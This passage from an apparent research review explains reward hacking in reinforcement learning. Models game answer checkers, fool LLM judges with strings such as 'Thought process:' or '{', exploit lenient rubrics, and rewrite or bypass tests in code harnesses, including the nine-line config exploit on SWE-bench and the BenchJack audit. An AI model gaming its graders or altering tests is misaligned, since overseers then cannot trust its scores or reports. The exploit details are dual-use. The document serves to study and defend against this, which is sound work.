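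Both models started at roughly 20%. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, whereas the "python" trigger left it far worse than before training.

The models did more than insert the rewarded word into their usual answers. With "Certainly", Qwen began its response with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Both habits earned high training reward, but only the first was compatible with solving the problem.

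The plateau begins once all four responses to a problem contain "Certainly". All four then pass and receive equal rewards, so the model learns no arithmetic from them. The 10% tolerance had the same effect, with the false-positive rate approaching 100% by about step 50.

The word triggers imitate weaknesses of language-model judges, so they aren't evidence that real answer checkers have these weaknesses. The tolerance resembles real answer checkers more closely. In an additional test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already had some ability at the task, Egashira and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.01%, the same as in the off-by-one checker. Accuracy stayed on a plateau at that setting and collapsed at every larger one. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those provided little training signal for improvement. Because the task involves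 long decimals, the tolerance affected all the prompts, not only those with large answers.

Repeat runs with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed broadly the same pattern. The main uncertainty is whether the pattern holds outside simple arithmetic, where real checkers may have several interacting faults.

### Advantage times initial frequency

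To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a correct checker, measured before training. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the model's other attempts and negative if less often.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the trigger's initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but give no formula. A short calculation shows where the product comes from.

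Suppose that a model's accuracy is $p$, that a share $f$ of its responses contain the trigger, and that those responses have accuracy $p_t$. If all prompts are equally hard, the conditional advantage is $C=(p_t-p)/\sigma$, where $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Now let a faulty checker make every response with the trigger slightly more likely, multiplying its probability by $1+\varepsilon$. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the new accuracy is

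$$p'=\frac{p+\varepsilon f p_t}{1+\varepsilon f}\approx p+\varepsilon f(p_t-p)=p+\varepsilon\,\sigma\,fC$$

So a small push towards the trigger changes true accuracy in proportion to $fC$. Accuracy falls most at first when the trigger is common and goes with wrong answers, and it doesn't fall when the model never produces the trigger. Egashira and colleagues saw the second case with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" during training and had a learning curve that resembled the one with a correct checker.

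They tested the idea on about 60 three-word phrases, with a separate training run for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

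The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the more frequent one, "reason step by step", destroyed the model's performance. The model learned to repeat the prompt, which contains that phrase, and gave no answer. With "let me verify", the model learned to solve the problems without using the phrase.

The product describes only the initial effect on training, so it is a poor guide to the final loss when it is positive. "To the result" is correlated with correct answers and should help at first, but the run ended at 68% because the phrase eventually guaranteed a reward, which removed the incentive to improve. The sign helps distinguish plateaus from collapses, and for negative triggers the frequency helps predict whether the model will pick up the habit at all. All the phrases started at frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about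 much rarer ones.

How often "python" is rewarded also matters. When it was rewarded only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on true correctness and doesn't change with the reward rate.

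Comparing expected rewards probably explains it better. If responses with "python" are nearly always wrong, their average reward is about 0.5 when the trigger is rewarded half the time. Ordinary attempts average about 0.2 at the start but overtake the trigger once the model's accuracy passes 50%. When the trigger is rewarded 80% of the time, they need an accuracy of about 80% to overtake it. Qwen's accuracy in that run did fall at first and then recover after about step 100. When the trigger is always rewarded, ordinary attempts can never average a higher reward.

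In a run with many environments, $f$ is the trigger's frequency across all the prompts that use the faulty checker, but the conditional advantage can differ between environments. For example, writing Python might correlate with correct answers in a data analysis environment where the code runs, and with wrong answers in an arithmetic environment where it doesn't. The same fault could then cause a plateau in some environments and a collapse in others.

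### Changing language or format to avoid rejection

Models also learn to avoid wrong rejections. In the most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every response in English, even correct ones. Almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its responses.

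Smaller changes are more likely in practice. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common LaTeX marker, the models stopped using the marker and finished within a point of their normal accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a real checker, Math-Verify, learned to append `\boxed{}` to pass it.

The answers in these cases are correct, so a change of format isn't a reward hack in itself, but it makes reward hacks harder to find. If a model learns the format that a shared extractor can read reliably, its reward rises in every dataset that uses the extractor, even though the model hasn't become better at maths. Rescoring the leaderboard almost tripled the scores of DeepSeek models without any change to the models, which shows how large such a rise could be.

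Avoiding one fault can affect whether a model exploits another. Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with a reward for "Certainly", giving the ban priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, never learned to use "Certainly", and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. If a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve by changing its style.

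### Are rule-based checkers hard to game?

Many developers choose rule-based checkers because they consider them difficult to exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, the developers of PRIME, another training method, called exact matching unhackable. Huang and colleagues found some support for this view when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Math-Verify and regularly compared its rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 training problems. The rewards and verdicts stayed close, whereas a run with a fine-tuned language-model judge ended in reward hacking.

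The claim is true of wrong rejections, which account for most of the errors that Huang and colleagues measured. They can slow learning or change a model's style, but they never reward a wrong answer. The claim is also true of random errors, because a model can't learn to trigger them. Some systematic false positives are useless to a model too. For example, a checker that accepts h + 1 for m + 1 is clearly wrong, but a model has to solve almost the whole problem before it can benefit.

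High precision doesn't rule out hacks that exploit rare false positives. Huang and colleagues measured precision on responses from a model that they had not trained against those checkers, and a fault that is rare in such responses can become common during training. Their comparison with GPT-4o could also miss a hack that works on only a small group of problems. If 1% of the 1,000 sampled problems had large answers, a hack confined to them could change the average by at most one percentage point. Their run also used Math-Verify, which rejected all the off-by-one answers in Xin's audit, so it provides no evidence about checkers with the looser tolerance.

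A model can game a checker's tolerance when approximating an answer is easier than calculating it. It still needs a new approximation for each problem, whereas a word such as "python" works on all of them.

Checkers that test only a stand-in for the intended result are easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to work out a general rule from examples, but its checker tests only whether the examples get the right labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was deterministic and compared the labels correctly, but it accepted a list of labels when the task required a rule.

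## One language-model judge scoring many datasets

Rule-based checkers work best on short answers in predictable forms. For longer or more varied answers, developers often use a language model as the judge. It reads the question, the response and a reference answer, and replies YES or NO. The grading prompt doesn't have to mention a subject, so the same model and instructions can score datasets of school arithmetic, chemistry and history. A response that fools the judge may then earn reward on all of these datasets.

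### A training run that ended in two words

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection drawn from the web, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times larger, as the judge. Partway through training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model drifted far from its starting point.

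It had stopped answering the questions. On 5,000 new ones, 94.26% of its outputs were only "Thought Process:" and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

This dataset's reward chart would have looked like a success, because the judge's verdicts were the reward. The collapse in response length revealed the failure.

### The same response on five datasets

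Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, which they call master keys. Four are a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six are openers such as "Solution", including translations. They submitted each key as the whole response to every question in five test sets and counted how often each judge replied YES. The prompt for general-purpose judges told them to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so the instructions already covered these responses. The rates for "Thought process:" were:

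| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR (general questions) | NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | AIME (harder competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 73.0% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| General-Verifier | 17.3% | 26.7% | 37.9% | 55.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
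| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

General-Verifier is a small model fine-tuned for grading, and the others are general-purpose models.

The flaw is in the judge, so it appears across the datasets that judge scores. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B accepted the opener on at least two thirds of the questions in every dataset. The dataset also affects the rate, but in different directions for different judges. AIME was one of the safest datasets with GPT-4o as the judge and the most exposed with Claude Sonnet 4. A developer would be wrong to blame AIME for the second result.

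If a model trained on all five datasets with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and learned this opener, its reward would approach 67% to 91%, depending on the dataset. The rise would be close to uniform, so no dataset would stand out, although 82% on AIME should look suspicious for a 7-billion-parameter model.

A judge like GPT-4o would produce a different chart. GPT-4o accepted the opener on 22% of MATH problems, so the opener scores higher on average than an honest attempt only on problems that the model solves less than 22% of the time. A model that learned to use it just on those problems would raise each dataset's average only slightly. The same kind of fault can therefore raise scores uniformly if the judge nearly always accepts the opener, or be diluted in the averages if the judge accepts it only occasionally.

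### A newer judge accepts a different string

These judges are now old. The Qwen2.5 models date from September 2024, the Claude model dates from May 2025, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1 through an API version from January 2025.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges on 471 maths problems. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the best-known key, "Thought process:", on only 3.2% of the problems, but accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. A developer who tested this judge with only the best-known key would have missed its weakness to the brace. The audit covers only open models, so it doesn't show how current closed models would do.

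### A more accurate judge that was easier to hack

Huang and colleagues, whose tests of rule-based checkers appear in the previous section, also tried to build a better judge by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for grading. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, the model's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems. As in INTELLECT-3, the judge received only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Math-Verify rejects a lone "{", so that answer goes to the judge, whose YES is final.

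GPT-4o again provided the oracle reward. The training reward stayed close to it until about iteration 450, then jumped. The oracle reward fell steeply towards the end of the run. The model had learned to submit either a single symbol such as "{" or long gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on maths benchmarks, slightly above the 55.0% from training with Math-Verify alone and below the 57.3% from training with the judge before it was fine-tuned.

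Huang and colleagues, who trained on one dataset at a time, found reward hacking again on a second maths dataset and on general science questions. In a mixed run, rewards on all the datasets that used the judge would probably jump at about the same time, since they train the same model. A sudden joint jump is easier to notice than a slow joint rise, but a per-dataset chart would still not show whether the model had made a breakthrough or found a hack. The oracle reward did show this in their runs, although GPT-4o was not an ideal oracle because it accepts some master keys itself, and judges tend to share some errors.

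The judge that resisted hacking, xVerify-3B-Ia, is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict directly. The hacked judge was generative and wrote out its reasoning first. In training, the gap between xVerify's reward and the oracle reward stayed below 0.004. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues tried 13 hacking patterns on a range of judges. On the six they present as representative, xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the responses, whereas the hacked judge accepted 10.6% to 35.0%, depending on the pattern.

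Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A misleading response can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes before its verdict, whereas a discriminative judge writes no reasoning. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a judge to ignore features unrelated to correctness.

The first reason can't be sufficient, because Zhao and colleagues told their general-purpose judges to reply with a single word, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted "Thought process:" on up to 90.9% of questions. Asking for reasoning has mixed effects. When they had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-7B's average false-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. The second reason fits the evidence better, but nobody in these studies trained two judges that differ only in whether they write out their reasoning.

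### Which fault a model finds first

The judge that Huang and colleagues started from had plenty of faults as well, yet their model did not exploit them. They suspected that the model was too weak to find them. Lyu and colleagues offer a more precise account, based on what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the model's responses that use a given pattern before training, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. Exposure is the number of times per step the pattern would earn reward at the start of training.

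Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges and 256 responses per step. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. The model exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. On hard problems, it exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge in all three runs and their original judge in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

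Lyu and colleagues first had to teach the model the hacking patterns by mixing them into its fine-tuning data. Without that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which fault a model will find first than about how often models find one. The 7-billion-parameter models in the two earlier cases hacked without this training.

Exposure can also help estimate the effect of sharing a judge across datasets, although Lyu and colleagues used a single judge in each run. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses use a pattern and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. If the judge scores all 256 responses in a step, the exposure is 2.3, which is above the lowest value at which hacking occurred. If it scores only a tenth of them, the exposure is 0.23. In their runs, the time until a hack took hold was roughly proportional to one over the exposure, so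 the hack would take about ten times as long in the second case. If this relationship carries over to mixed runs, giving a judge more datasets to score would speed up the discovery of its faults.

Hacking occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts, but not on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. A false positive on a hard problem is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. In a run with many datasets, early signs of hacking would therefore be concentrated in each dataset's hard problems, and averaging over easy and hard problems would dilute them.

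### A judge overloaded on one kind of scenario

The faults described so far worked wherever the judge did the scoring. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, a shared judge could be exploited on only one kind of task. *Gaia2* sets its scenarios in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps. An AI agent might have to reschedule a meeting, or find out which city most of the user's friends live in.

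One verifier scores all the scenarios by comparing each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of the actions a correct solution needs. It uses exact rules to check details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge to check flexible content such as the wording of a message.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it in search scenarios. In these scenarios, the agent has to look things up, and the only action that counts is sending the user the answer. The agent filled this message with increasingly complicated strings that resembled code, full of nested conditions and variable names. One example contained no useful information. The judge could not handle the strings and accepted them.

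The judge presumably had the same weakness in other scenarios, but in those an agent usually has to complete several actions in the right order, and many of their details have to pass the exact rules. In a search scenario, exploiting this weakness was nearly enough to earn the reward. Tasks that share a component are not necessarily equally exposed, because other components may block the hack.

A chart with a separate line for search would probably have shown this hack, because search reward would have climbed while the rest stayed flat. Plotting Gaia2 as one environment would have diluted the rise, since search makes up only a fifth of the 800 core scenarios. In a training set with the same mix, a 50-point rise in search would lift the average by 10 points. Froger and colleagues give no reward curves or counts for the exploit, so its size is unknown.

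They stopped it by adding a "style" check to the verifier. The check does not depend on the task, so it works in every scenario without anyone having to know which ones are vulnerable. On 450 ordinary, hand-labelled attempts, the verifier's precision was 0.99. As with the rule-based checkers, that figure comes from agents that had not trained against the verifier.

### Partial credit under a weak judge

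Many open-ended tasks have no single reference answer, so developers write a rubric for each prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, such as "mentions that the drug can cause drowsiness". A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the share of points earned.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with one run for each pairing of subject and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) had no influence on training.

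At every checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last one. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it, and weighted it by its points:

| Share of new credit that was wrong | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

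By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits the model was receiving were wrong. The true share may be higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member rejected it. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while under the strong judge they rose until the end. Each pairing had only one training run, but larger models trained under the weak judge on medical questions showed the same pattern.

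This hack has no trigger phrase. The weak judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), implied something it should have stated (35%), or was only on the right topic (29%). These figures combine all four runs, and the proportions were nearly the same in both subjects and for both judges. But the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, whereas before training its false-positive rate had been only two to four times as high.

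A per-subject chart would have shown reward rising in both medicine and science, with no jump and no collapse in length. Reward also rose under the strong judge, where it mostly reflected real gains on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce those responses with the rubric hidden. This gap normally shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unaided. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through the run, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer can use the gap to tell when a run has stopped improving, but not which criteria are at fault.

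A better judge does not fix a poor rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded including something, and few penalised errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The fault is in how people or models write rubrics, so it can affect any dataset built the same way, whichever judge scores it.

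### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the master-key fault by retraining the judge. They began with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these sentences NO because they typically announce a plan without solving anything. The judges trained on the combined data are called Master-RMs.

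| Judge built on Qwen2.5-7B | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The rates cover all ten keys and five datasets, and none of the keys was in the added training data. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded responses. The truncated answers mainly removed the remaining acceptances on NaturalReasoning, where the second judge still accepted "Thought process:" on 10.9% of questions. The retrained judge agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary responses as closely as the second judge did.

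However, ten keys are a small test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used an automated search to find short, natural-looking strings that judges accept. On each of four datasets, at least one of these strings fooled a Master-RM on 2% to 10% of the questions.

They also used the strings as training data for the judges. For Omni-Judge, a maths judge, the false-positive rate on strings held out from training fell from 30.4% to 10.0% when the training examples were balanced across nine kinds of string, but was about 32% with unbalanced examples from the same pool. A fresh search then found 3,954 new strings, and the judge trained on balanced examples had a false-positive rate of 12.3% on those.

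A hardened judge may be enough for some runs, even if it still makes mistakes. With an ordinary Qwen3-30B judge, five of ten training runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K collapsed into false positives, but none did with the hardened version. This may be because a lower false-positive rate means the hack is rewarded less often at the start. If so, the hack could still emerge in a longer run, or with a model that more often writes the strings that still fool the judge.

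Blocking a single known string is much weaker. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and in each run the model exploited a different one. Making a judge more resistant to empty answers also doesn't fix its other faults. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error, and a judge that rejects "Thought process:" may still give full credit to an answer that meets only half of a criterion.

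### Removing the question from the judge's prompt

Zhao and colleagues found a cheaper defence, which is to show the judge only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate over the ten keys changed as follows:

| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
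| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

A large judge may sometimes solve the problem itself and compare its own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. It cannot do this when it isn't shown the question. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt has a drawback, because a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues included it in the prompts of their fine-tuned judges for context. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend removing it for maths but advise caution elsewhere. If a developer removed it for all five datasets, this would fix the fault almost completely on four of them, but an empty response to a NaturalReasoning question would still earn reward about half the time. The hack would then be largely confined to one dataset, and a per-dataset chart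 would be more likely to show it.

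## Test harnesses that the model's own code can alter

Answer checkers and judges only read a response, but a test harness has to run the program it grades, and the program may then interfere with the grading.

### How a harness runs tests

In a typical software environment, a model fixes a bug in an existing project. The harness starts a container, an isolated system that holds the project and the software it depends on. The model edits files and runs commands there until it finishes. The harness then copies in the tests and starts a test runner, a standard program that runs the tests and reports the results. If the required tests pass, the model gets the reward.

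The tests usually run in the same container the model worked in, because they need the project, its dependencies and the model's changes. The model can therefore leave files that the test runner will load, or replace a system program that a test relies on. Its code may also run inside the test runner's process, where it can change how the runner behaves. The harness then reads a test report produced in a container the model controlled.

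Each task has its own tests, but the same code copies them in, runs them and reads the report. A fault in that code therefore affects every task.

The harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, restores the test files before grading, so editing them has no effect. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found five models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version screened by human reviewers. None of the edits worked. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the harness doesn't remove new files. A model can add a configuration file that the test runner loads automatically, and nine lines in that file are enough to turn every result into a pass. The same file works on almost all of the tasks because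 nothing in it depends on the bug.

*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent could overwrite the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

### Ten benchmarks and ten exploits

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a first audit of eight agent benchmarks. Their automated exploits solved none of the tasks. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the exploits still scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and 73% on OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer).

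The team's paper followed in May and covers ten benchmarks. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, find the places where the evaluator handles something a model controls, and write an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main fault behind the exploit |
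|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | Harness accepts results that the model can change |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 731 | Shared environment; changeable results |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Shared environment; changeable results |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Shared environment |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Shared environment |
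| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Changeable results |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning | 75 | Answers within reach; gaps in the scoring logic |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 | Answers within reach; weak text matching |
| NetArena | Networks | 5,030 | Evaluator runs the model's output as code |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Evaluator runs the model's output as code |

One exploit per benchmark passed nearly every task on nine of the ten benchmarks. Those nine have 7,711 tasks in total. AgentBench was the only benchmark where the exploit passed less than 90% of tasks. It combines several kinds of task, and the exploit passed every task in one subset, dbbench.

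Two more faults recur in the audit, though neither is the main way to exploit any benchmark. A response can contain instructions aimed at a language-model judge, and an agent can have permissions it doesn't need, such as administrator rights or internet access.

Wang and colleagues counted 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Flaws in scoring logic were common but usually needed a new exploit for each task. Failures to separate the agent from the evaluator were less common, but an exploit for one tended to work on every task. A developer who fixed the most common type first would therefore leave the flaws that affect the most tasks until later.

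The audit shows that these benchmarks are exploitable, but it doesn't show what training on them produces. BenchJack's agent had instructions to cheat and could read the harness's code, whereas a model in training normally sees only the task and must find the exploit by chance. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of graders for agents, but no studies of training against those graders.

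Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Patches can't do much when the agent and the evaluator run in the same process, because the agent can often get around them. The four benchmarks that improved had better designs to begin with, including stronger isolation. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

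### What models learn when they can change the tests

CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that learned during training to hard-code the values a test expects or to bypass the tests. The detailed measurements come from smaller models and from loopholes that researchers deliberately left open.

One experiment used medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. A function containing the tests graded each solution, and the prompt briefly mentioned that function's name. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, the model's version replaced the real one and graded the solution instead. The prompt did not hint that this was possible.

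Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO training. By the end of the 200-step runs, about 79% of its responses to held-out problems passed only the tests the model had written itself. Another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway, so checking only for correctness would not have flagged them. A model trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time.

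The researchers then tried using a monitor to flag hacks during training. They either penalised the flagged responses or left them out of the update:

- With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and exclusion kept it at 0.9%. Both versions ended up better at programming than the model that trained without a loophole, which the researchers had not expected.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only about 80% of the time during training with penalties. Hacking still stayed at 0%. A perfect monitor that the researchers had degraded to 90% accuracy did worse, with an average of 15% because hacking took off in one run.
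- A language-model judge gave some protection when its flags led to penalties, but the model learned less programming. When the flags only excluded responses, two of three runs ended in hacking.
- Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

With only three runs per setting, the ranking of these methods is uncertain. Exclusion probably did worse because it never discourages the hack. Correct responses that also replaced the function stayed in the training data, so the hack could continue to become more common.

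In a second experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models rewrite the tests that graded their code. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. In roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then turned to solving the problems, so a developer who checked at step 20 would have seen hacking in decline. But the models had little success on the harder problems, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded. Gupta and Joshi report that one of the models, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of problems.

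Wu and Tang also found a direction in the model's activations that tracked the hacking. When they reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell to 24.9% and its success rate rose to 12.0%.

### A habit that came from the fine-tuning data

Models may learn to alter tests in an earlier stage of training and continue doing so later. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. It can cheat by changing the numbers or the target, or by making the test always pass. Checking the arithmetic against the original problem gives the exact true reward.

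The researchers first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice, so the successful cheats stayed in and made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples.

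That was enough to make two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hack in 80 to 90% of responses at their peak, while their accuracy at the actual game collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The smaller models' resistance depended on seeing few bad examples. In a further test with 2,000 examples, 5% to 20% of them cheats, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80%.

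The same faulty test let the cheats through the filter and then rewarded them in training. Developers who reuse a grader to select fine-tuning data could have this problem without noticing it.

The examples also influenced which hack a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without them, changed the target to a number it could reach. The same edit disables the test on every problem, while changing the target requires new arithmetic each time. The final hacking rate was 96% for the 7B model and 61% for the 3B model, but the models also differed in size and preparation, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the 7B model's hack being more reusable.

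Khalifa and colleagues then tested the trained models on a different set of tasks, HumanEval's Python exercises, and counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models now copied expected values from the visible tests instead of disabling the tests. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, labelled the solutions and agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increases are large. Hacking can evidently spread between environments through the model as well as through shared code. When it spreads through the model, repairing the first harness would not undo what the model had learned.

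Removing the cheats before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any version. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved accuracy, and they need no oracle in this environment because the harness can detect forbidden changes by the model by comparing the files before and after. Instructions not to touch the tests reduced hacking too, but the stricter wording reduced accuracy to zero.

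### Tests that are too weak for one task

Even a completely secure harness can reward wrong programs if its tests check too little. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each task's tests on them. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 tasks (28.5%), nine of them on the first attempt and five after the model had seen the logs of its failures. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a single attempt produced a wrong patch that passed on four of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

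Each of these faults affects only one task. An incorrect patch that passes the tests for one bug in Django, a web framework, earns no reward on the next bug.

Rajan also examined 134 sets of results developers submitted to SWE-bench Verified. At the same human-rated difficulty, pass rates averaged 14 points higher on the tasks with weak tests. That suggests models benefit from weak tests, but the comparison used the same 49 tasks for every submission, and all 14 weak ones came from two of the 12 software projects. Something else about those two projects could account for part of the gap.

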